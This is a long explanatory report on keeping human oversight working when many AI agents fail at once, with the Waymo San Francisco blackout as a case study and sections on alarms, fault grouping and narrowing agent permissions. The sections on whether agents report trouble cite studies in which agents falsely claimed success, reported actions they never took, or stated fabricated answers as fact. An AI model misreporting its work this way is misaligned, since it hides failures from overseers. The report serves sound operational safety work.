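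Medicine offers evidence on how people respond to repeated prompts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care and warned them about drugs. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

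Acceptance did not depend on how many patients the clinicians saw. It also did not decline over time for newly introduced reminders, as it would have if the clinicians had simply grown numb to them. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who trigger more reminders, may explain part of the pattern. Still, the results suggest that crowding and repetition, both of which a shared fault produces, reduce acceptance more than a heavy patient load does.

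Overloaded people in the clinic ignored the prompt. A reviewer who has to choose between "approve" and "refuse" may instead approve too readily, especially when nearly every recent case deserved approval. Suppose 15 of the fleet's 300 ordinary exceptions in an hour, or one in 20, should be refused. If the 1,200 extra requests are all harmless, the share falls to one in 100, and the reviewer sees long runs of cases where "approve" is correct.

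*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory test of the effect of such rarity. Volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The figures may not carry over to reading an agent's request, which is a different task, but people doing either task face the same pressure to expect the usual answer.

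Evidence about people who approve AI agents' requests comes mainly from software developers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from 2026, found that new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in.

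That habit suits a developer watching one agent. A reviewer who serves 50 agents cannot watch them all and depends on each agent to ask at the right moment. Anthropic's data also come from ordinary use, with no sudden rise in requests, and do not count the harmful actions that users let through, so they cannot show how quickly a review team's accuracy would fall during a burst. An operator could measure this in a drill by mixing test cases with known answers into the queue and counting the mistakes at different arrival rates.

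### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to the utility, PG&E, the significant outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had lost power. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

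A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice. They do not drive the car. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The number may have been different on the night of the blackout, two months earlier.

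One person can serve 43 cars if the cars need help at different times, but the blackout caused many of them to send the same request within a few hours. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once, 70 assistants would each have had about 12 requests, even with none from other cities. The real peak was probably lower, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time.

By Waymo's account, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise well above normal, and the assistants took longer than usual to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots. It had already started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities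 had lost power.

In the example fleet, a 55-minute burst would leave about 1,000 cases waiting. Nobody outside Waymo can do the same calculation for its fleet. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents competing drivers, pointed out that Waymo had withheld the number of confirmation requests, the response times, and the number of cars that stalled at intersections while waiting.

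Waymo disclosed that its cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. State rules define these as stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff retrieved the car manually in the rest, at most 64 cases, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

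The total overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an answer about a dark signal. Waymo cautioned that it also includes stops caused by erratic human drivers, heavier traffic and routine conditions such as a congested merge. Without an expert reviewing each stop, the company said, it could not always tell whether the car had needed help. The total also understates the disruption because it leaves out stalls of less than two minutes. The Taxi Workers Alliance objected that these can also cause long tailbacks when the lights are out.

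*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the same day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one driverless vehicle. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

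Two of the incidents happened while requests were piling up. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters set out for a burning building in Chinatown, where another Waymo car blocked a fire unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

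The hotline had become a second overloaded queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Each car still stuck in the first queue could lead to more hotline calls from dispatchers who were already busy. The blackout had increased the day's emergency calls by about 40%, to 3,978, and SFMTA notes that the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. The Fire Department received 801 calls for service in 24 hours, 58% above its average.

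Waymo had some warning that the hotline was weak. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The cars still had to park or get to a depot through streets with dark signals and heavy traffic, and people may also have reported some incidents late. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana told the mayor that all the reported locations were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

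Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four. City officials consider their figures too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of record keeping, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stoppages partly to a loss of mobile phone service, which cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's filing mentions no such loss and attributes the delay to the volume of requests. Waymo's explanation is more consistent with the fact that nearly all the stopped cars later drove on.

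Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested another reason the delays could have grown before Waymo published its explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argued that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can create "spiraling delays" beyond those that a lack of staff would cause alone. Photographs from that Saturday showed driverless taxis blocking one another. If the car at the front of a line needs an answer, releasing the cars behind it first achieves nothing, so an assistant has to know which car is holding up the others. Smith thinks this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. If this happened in the example fleet, some of the 400 answers an hour would produce no movement, and each useful answer would come later than calculated.

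### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages, but the company concluded that it had to adapt them to its current fleet size. A rule that makes one car in ten ask for help produces two requests in a fleet of 20 cars and 80 in a fleet of 800, and in a blackout those requests arrive at about the same time.

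In its January filing, Waymo described two corrections. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals surge, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests.

In the example fleet, if an alert led the operator to stop the extra requests ten minutes into the fault, the backlog would be about 180 cases instead of 2,200. That depends on setting the alert's threshold low enough and on somebody acting at once.

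Giving the agents better information reduces the number of cases that reach the team. The team can handle only 100 of the 1,200 extra cases each hour, so the agents would have to resolve at least 1,100, or about 92%, themselves to keep the backlog from growing. If they resolved only half, the backlog would still grow by 500 cases an hour. A blackout marker can plausibly remove most of the questions about dark signals because they all have the same explanation. It would help much less with the other stops in Waymo's total, such as those caused by erratic drivers and blocked lanes.

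Waymo also worked on the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at a later hearing before the city's supervisors, Waymo representative Sam Cooper said the company had ensured an open line of communication for large-scale events. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and set up triage to deal with urgent problems first. Triage doesn't increase the number of cases a team can settle, but it can keep a blocked ambulance from waiting behind dozens of less urgent calls, as long as the urgent cases are few enough for the staff to handle. Waymo's representatives would not tell the supervisors how long the disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic or when the company would expand its capacity to respond.

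### The dispute over the lesson

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of cars blocking the roads.

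William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the traffic jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra human check. He also told CBS News that reducing human interference would make driverless cars safer, and that people hesitate to leave robots in control in an emergency even though robots now drive better than humans.

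The 7,000 crossings give Riggs some support. Waymo maintains that its cars recognised and handled dark signals in the vast majority of situations, and each confirmation that only repeated the software's conclusion added delay but no safety. Human answers can also be wrong, and the software, though able to reject bad advice, does not always do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

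Whether the check was worth making depends mainly on how often assistants answered "no" and what those refusals prevented. If assistants refused one request in a thousand and each refusal avoided only a slight delay, Waymo could drop most of the checks. If they refused one in 20 and some of those refusals prevented collisions, removing the checks during a blackout would be dangerous. Waymo has not published these figures. All seven driverless vehicle companies that Markey's office questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff step in. The Taxi Workers Alliance quotes a witness who saw Waymo cars repeatedly driving through dark intersections, but this is one person's report on social media and does not show whether those cars had permission.

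Riggs's remedy also works only for questions that the agents can answer well on their own. After an earthquake, a car might meet cracked roads, fallen cables and people directing traffic by hand, and it would have better reasons to ask. Koopman's remedy works for any kind of question, because a parked car has far fewer to ask, but it is hard to time. Waymo reported no notable trouble with dark signals in the early afternoon, yet firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had already had to move one of its cars. If Waymo had treated that as the first sign of trouble, it would have suspended service three and a half hours earlier because of one car among hundreds.

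Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A backup team would help if the main one lost power or communications. In a burst of requests, it would help only as much as the same number of extra staff, and a second team as large as the first would still leave the example fleet with a growing queue.

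Waymo's corrections borrow from both Koopman and Riggs: the alert allows an earlier response, and the blackout marker reduces the need for human confirmation. The company has also begun to act before forecast emergencies. On 23 November 2026, it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area ahead of storms expected over Thanksgiving, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

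## Recognising one cause behind many exceptions

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert for surges in requests. An operator who wants a similar alert has to decide how large a surge should trigger it, and then work out what the exceptions in the surge have in common. Neither step helps with a silent fault, which may produce no surge.

### Setting an alarm

The example fleet raises 300 exceptions an hour on an ordinary day, or 25 every five minutes. If the agents fail independently, the count in each five-minute window follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for unrelated events that occur at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so here it is 5, and nearly all windows contain between 15 and 35 exceptions. During the shared fault, a window contains 125, which is 20 standard deviations above the mean.

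Any sensible threshold would catch that fault in its first full window, when the backlog is about 90 cases. The choice of threshold matters for smaller faults, which can also overload the team. Suppose a fault adds 180 exceptions an hour. The average rises to 40 per window, or 480 an hour. The 20 reviewers can settle 400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Average time to notice the smaller fault |
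|---|---|---|
| 35 exceptions | 10 a day | 6 minutes |
| 40 exceptions | One a day | 10 minutes |
| 45 exceptions | One every 17 days | 21 minutes |
| 50 exceptions | One every 16 months | 71 minutes |

The false-alarm column comes from applying exact Poisson probabilities to the 288 windows in a day. A normal (bell-shaped) curve would underestimate false alarms because high counts are more common in a Poisson distribution. For the threshold of 50, the normal curve predicts only one in about 33 years.

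If one real fault occurs each month, a threshold of 40 produces about 30 false alarms for every real one, and staff will probably start to ignore it. At 45, roughly one alarm in three is real, and at 50, about 19 in 20 are. A false alarm that automatically restricts 1,000 agents is far more disruptive than one that makes somebody look at a screen for two minutes, so an operator can use two thresholds, such as 40 to notify a person and 50 to restrict the agents automatically.

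*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, which means noticing a shift quickly while keeping false alarms rare. A classic method, the cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one window to the next. In the example fleet, the operator would subtract 32 from each window's count, add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. On an ordinary day, the total stays near zero because each window lowers it by 7 on average. During the smaller fault, it rises by 8 a window. An alarm set at a total of 30 would detect this fault after about 22 minutes on average, with fewer than one false alarm every 12 years. The single-window threshold of 45 is about as fast but gives a false alarm every 17 days.

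All these figures assume that the ordinary rate is steady, and in most fleets it isn't. If Monday mornings bring 50% more work, the fleet raises 37.5 exceptions per window with nothing wrong, and even the threshold of 50 produces a false alarm about every three hours. The operator can set a separate baseline for each hour of the week. Dividing the number of exceptions by the number of tasks also helps, because a busy hour hardly changes the share of tasks that end in an exception, whereas a shared fault raises it. The standard deviation should also come from the fleet's own records, because minor shared faults make real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

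### Grouping the exceptions

A busy hour brings more exceptions of every kind, while a shared fault usually brings many of one kind. To tell the two apart, the operator needs a record, for every exception, of the model and its version, the tool the agent was using, the type of error, the place, and the time. Software can then count the exceptions that share each value or combination of values.

These counts also make the alarm more sensitive. Suppose the fleet's ordinary exceptions fall into 20 equally common types, each averaging 1.25 per window. The smaller fault adds 15 exceptions of one type, bringing that type to about 16. An alarm set to go off at 10 exceptions of any one type would detect the fault in its first window 96% of the time. Across all 20 types, it would give a false alarm about once every seven months. The alarm on the fleet's total, with its threshold set at 50, took 71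 minutes to detect the same fault.

The operator has to compare the exceptions with the tasks that went well in the same period, because a value that most of the exceptions share may just be common across the fleet. If 95% of the fleet runs on one model, about 95% of exceptions will come from that model whatever has gone wrong. Suppose 102 of the 125 exceptions in a window involve the payment tool, but only a tenth of all tasks use it. The payment tool, or something it depends on, is then much more likely to be the cause than the model. The dependency map narrows the search further, since the cause should be something that the affected agents use and the unaffected ones don't.

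An error's type does not always identify its cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classified 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects by symptom and root cause. Changes in outside software packages caused 93% of the faults that appeared as installation errors. But the most common cause of unhandled exceptions, which are errors that no part of the program deals with, accounted for only 42% of them. That cause was a failure to pass error information along. As an error travels through several layers of software, a generic message can replace the details of the original problem. A fleet's exceptions may therefore share a cause even when their messages differ, or have several causes behind one message. Recording the error where it first occurs helps in both cases.

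Shah and colleagues studied bug reports from developers, so their percentages may not apply to a deployed fleet, where installation errors are rare. Their classification is more useful for warning which symptoms are ambiguous.

Once a group stands out, the operator opens a single incident and attaches the matching cases to it. New matching exceptions go to the incident instead of the review queue. In the example fleet, this removes about 100 cases from the queue every five minutes and leaves the 25 ordinary ones, which the team can handle comfortably. The incident also needs one person in charge and a record of the earliest matching case, which gives a first estimate of when the fault began.

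### One decision for the whole group

Over two hours, the larger fault sends 2,400 extra cases to the example fleet's reviewers. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 120 hours. If one cause explains them all, a person can make one decision for the whole group, such as holding every affected payment until the payment service recovers.

A single decision for many cases goes wrong when cases that look alike differ in a way that matters. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) gives an example from a simulated set of phone and web apps. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the payment app returned a server error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 and went on to pay the other seven. In another, it sent the money again, and Alex received $400.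 The task's automatic check passed both attempts because it tested only who had received money and whether each payment was for $200.

The agent would have seen the same error if the payment had failed. If a reviewer with hundreds of such cases orders the agents to retry them all, some people will be paid twice, and if the reviewer orders them to drop the payments, others will go unpaid. The agents can avoid both errors by looking up each payment first and sending only those that are missing. One person can still decide for the whole group by approving a procedure that software then applies to each case separately.

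Before applying the decision, reviewers can check a random sample of the group. Checking 60 cases takes three hours of work, or half an hour for six people. If the decision doesn't fit 5% of the group, the chance that it fits all 60 sampled cases is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if it fits every sampled case, reviewers can be about 95% confident that it doesn't fit at most 5% of the group. In a group of 2,400, 120 people could still get the wrong payment.

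The sample should therefore reveal a large hidden minority, but it may miss a rare exception that does serious harm. Reviewers should individually check the cases with the most at stake, such as the largest payments and any irreversible action. They can also draw part of the sample from each type of agent, each place and each hour. If a sampled case does not fit the group, they should find a recorded value that separates it from the others, split the group on that value, and sample each part again. Sampling has to continue while new cases arrive, because cases from a second fault that produces the same error would otherwise join the group unnoticed.

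### Faults that produce no exceptions

A silent fault can leave the review queue looking normal. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools of the kind that agents use in biology and found 91 failures that neither the agent nor its user would have noticed. The errors passed into results that looked valid. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the tools' own programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects an agent to each tool.

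An operator can look for such faults by regularly giving the agents reference tasks, which have known answers. Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many tasks. Suppose the agents normally get 90% of them right and a fault lowers this to 85%. With 50 tasks, the fault adds two or three failures to the usual five, which is only slightly more than one standard deviation. With 300 tasks, it adds 15 to the usual 30, or about three standard deviations.

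Even a set of 300 tasks is too small to detect a fault that affects only a few requests. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would have affected two or three tasks in 300 at its initial rate of 0.8%, and 48 at its peak of 16%. If poor routing doubled a task's chance of failing from 10% to 20%, those 48 tasks would have produced about five extra failures, well within the normal range. Anthropic also notes that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Reference tasks sent from a single account at one time of day could all have missed the faulty servers.

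Operators can also compare a model with its own past behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers let customers see these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests a single token every hour and looks for a shift in the probabilities. The test ran for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. The paper puts the test's cost at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for two alternatives. The researchers asked some of the providers about the changes. Two of those providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

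This kind of test shows that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse, so a suspected change is best treated as a reason to run the reference tasks. The test has to balance false alarms against missed changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also considers cost, since a test that runs continuously on many models has to be cheap. If the provider still offers the older version, the operator can also keep some agents on it and compare the two groups on similar work.

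User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that when Claude Code declined that spring, users assumed they were doing something wrong. Complaints can also be justified without having one cause. After users reported that OpenAI's coding agent was getting worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large problem. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

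### How long Anthropic took to find its faults

Anthropic's two accounts of declining quality give dates for six separate faults:

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 days |
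| Lower default reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning discarded after a break | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to how requests were distributed. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), first reported that engineers had identified the causes.

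Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the decline. It relied on noisy evaluations, and the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, unless users submitted them as feedback. The error in choosing tokens also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it since December 2024 with a workaround for another bug, and exposed it when they removed the workaround. Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

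The 2026 faults escaped detection for partly different reasons. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, soon after the first change, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning in idle sessions passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The limit on message length had gone through several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage from this limit only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

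None of the three changes in 2026 affected the underlying model service, so an operator who sent reference tasks directly to the model would have found nothing wrong. The tasks have to run through the complete agent, in the version customers use, under real working conditions, including long breaks. More evaluations of the kind Anthropic already had would probably not have found the idle-session bug.

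### Whether agents report trouble

An alarm on exceptions works only if agents stop or ask for help when something is wrong. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models on this, using tasks that involved changes such as payments, orders and messages. In the runs with a faulty tool, one necessary action returned a server error that looked the same whether or not the action had taken effect. Averaged over the models, agents mishandled the fault in 49.7% of these runs, almost always by repeating the action without checking.

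That figure is an upper bound on the harm, because the app refused the repeated action in about half of the mishandled runs. The action took effect twice in 41% of them, or about 22% of all runs with a faulty tool. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra mishandled about 12% of their runs and completed as many tasks as they did without the fault, while Claude Sonnet 5 mishandled 77.5%.

Lia and Dipta also recorded how often an agent claimed success on an unfinished task or reported an action it had never taken. This happened in 27.4% of runs with no planted problem and in 39.8% of runs with a faulty tool. Of the runs that failed with no planted problem, 81% ended with a claim of success, and this rose to 88% when the researchers combined the faulty tool with three other hazards, such as misleading messages. Stronger models failed less often but still claimed success in most of their failures. For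 Fable 5.1, the shares were 62% with no planted problem and 82% with the combined hazards.

The experiment's instructions probably made these results worse. They told the agents to act entirely on their own and never ask for confirmation, although an agent could still end a task by reporting failure. An agent that can easily reach a person might do so more often. The mistaken claims are still a serious problem for an operator, because a task that an agent marks as complete never enters the review queue.

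How often agents report trouble also depends on the kind of fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents through 2,100 tasks with faulty tools and compared each answer with the truth. These are four of the nine faults they tested:

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
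| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents rarely requested incomplete or corrupted data a second time, probably because it looked like a normal result. If 1,000 tasks an hour met denied permissions in a fleet with the same rates, they would produce about 780 exceptions and 150 wrong answers. If they met missing data instead, they would produce about 220 exceptions and 380 wrong answers, so the more harmful fault would cause the smaller surge in exceptions. Two of the four agents ran on older Llama models, and the rates varied considerably. DeepSeek-V4 gave a false answer in 5.5% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they were correct about equally often.

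Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents noticed tool faults, using six models. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, and in 26.8% when it had worked correctly. If one in 20 plausible results were wrong, only about a tenth of the complaints about them would be justified. A single agent's doubt is therefore weak evidence, but a rise in reported problems from 27% to 59% of results across hundreds of agents would be hard to miss. The operator has to count the doubts in agents' working notes to see this rise, since many agents that have doubts carry on with the task and raise no exception.

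Telling agents to be careful may not help much. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, two Claude models noticed no more faults than before. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents usually gave a number even after a warning that a particular result was suspect, but wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when the prompt allowed agents to answer that the value could not be determined. Most agents needed that permission before they acted on the evidence, and only enforcement by the surrounding software was reliable across models.

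Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model watch the agents for signs of trouble, while ordinary code compared the values in each final answer with what the tools had returned. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. In an early version, the model judged whether an answer was false, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. Even the improved checks can miss a wrong answer if it matches bad data returned by a tool.

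An operator can get around that limit by checking the agents' claims against records that do not come from the faulty tool. For the refund agents, the operator could compare every reported refund with the bank's own list of payments each hour. This would reveal any refund that appears on only one list, or twice on the bank's list, even if every agent had reported success. The comparison also gives the operator a list of completed tasks to include in a look-back review.

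## Choosing a degraded mode and narrowing permissions

Once an operator suspects a shared fault, somebody has to decide how much the agents may still do. The appropriate limits can change even if nobody has modified the agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority may become inappropriate because a dependency has degraded, or because outside conditions differ from those in which the agent was evaluated.

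### Four choices and four questions

The operator can let the agents continue under closer monitoring, narrow their permissions, pause them, or return their work to people. Closer monitoring keeps the whole service running, but any harm continues while staff investigate. Narrowing permissions stops the riskiest actions and allows the rest. Pausing the agents stops new harm, but it also stops all useful work. People can take over only a small part of the load. If each of the example fleet's 1,000 agents takes six actions an hour, the fleet takes 6,000 actions an hour. Its 20 reviewers already spend three quarters of their time on ordinary exceptions.

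The choice depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to configuring agents in factories, suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the system would act on the result before then. An email to a customer fails the second test. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) follows OpenAI's guidance that risk also depends on an agent's permissions, its ability to change records, and the amount of money involved.

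Delay can also cause harm. An invoice due next week can wait an afternoon, but a driverless car shouldn't wait in a junction. An irreversible and urgent action should go to a person ahead of the rest of the queue.

The operator also needs to know whether the fault has made a service unavailable or impaired the agents' judgement. When a payment service is down, the agents can still make sound decisions and carry on with everything that doesn't involve payments. When the model or its information is wrong, every decision that relies on it is suspect, including an agent's decision about whether to ask for help.

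Operators rarely have a firm diagnosis in the first few minutes, but they may not need one. Suppose narrowing costs c an hour in delayed work, whether or not there is a fault, and prevents harm worth H an hour if the fault is real. If p is the probability that the fault is real, narrowing is worthwhile when pH > c, or

p > c/H.

If holding refunds costs $500 an hour and a real fault would lose $10,000 an hour, a 5% chance of a fault is enough to justify holding them. When staff can easily reverse an action, a fault does little harm, so closer monitoring may be enough until the evidence improves.

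For the four kinds of fault, these considerations suggest different first responses:

| Kind of fault | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | Hold the tasks that need the failed service and let the agents do the rest | The agents' judgement is sound, and repeated attempts add load to a struggling service |
| Silent | Remove irreversible actions that depend on the suspect component | The agents can't reliably tell which of their results are wrong |
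| Environmental | Give the affected agents one rule for the new condition, and send no new work into the affected area | Many agents are asking the same sensible question |
| Hostile | Revoke the exposed agents' credentials and pause them | An attacker can use any permission that remains |

For a loud fault, failover is another option if the backup doesn't share the fault. In every row, people may have to take over the few tasks that cannot wait, such as an order for medicine that a hospital ward needs today.

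### Ways of narrowing

A read-only agent can look up records but can't change them. A draft-only agent can also prepare a payment or a letter but can't send it. These limits help because an agent that only gives advice mostly wastes people's time when it goes wrong, while one that can act may make unsafe changes that staff are slow to reverse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, offers this as a qualitative rule, without measurements.

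Read-only agents can still do harm if people act on what they report. If the order database is wrong, an agent that only reads it will keep giving customers the wrong delivery dates. The operator may then have to stop the agent from answering or add a warning to its answers. Amazon Web Services' *Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends telling users whenever a fallback lowers the quality of the service.

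Operators can also disable a single tool. AWS's *Implement dynamic capability toggling* puts the switch at the gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and their tools, so operators don't have to reinstall the agent. Each switch needs a fallback that staff have tested, such as stored values in place of live data. Stored values help if the live feed goes down, but they may be wrong too if the feed has been wrong for a week.

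Caps on amounts and rates limit the loss while people look for the cause. The fleet can lose at most the hourly cap multiplied by the hours until someone stops the payments. The cap has to cover the whole fleet, because a limit of $500 an hour for each agent still lets 1,000 agents spend $500,000 an hour. An agent may also split one large payment into several small ones, so a cap on single payments needs to be paired with a cap on the total paid to each recipient.

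An operator can block all irreversible actions with one rule only if each action is already labeled as reversible or irreversible. Labeling only the tool may be too coarse, since the same delete command can remove a spare draft or the only copy of a contract. Saving the previous state before each change makes more actions reversible, so the operator has to block fewer.

An operator can also narrow permissions by giving agents short-lived credentials and then not renewing them, which works even if an agent no longer responds to commands. If each key to the payment system lasts 15 minutes, a fleet that makes 600 payments an hour could make up to 150 more before the last key expires. This method is therefore slower than a rule at the gateway, but it covers any route that bypasses the gateway. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a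 credential it doesn't hold, however it reasons. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends a separate identity for each agent, which lets an operator restrict one group without cutting off the others. But frequent renewal makes every agent depend on the service that issues the keys. If that service fails, they all lose access to the payment system within 15 minutes.

The restrictions also have to apply to work that one agent passes to another. Otherwise, an agent that can no longer make payments might ask a second agent to make them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that permissions shrink as work moves down a chain of agents. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a delegated action gets the lowest permission level of any agent in the chain.

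### Why the limits belong in the access system

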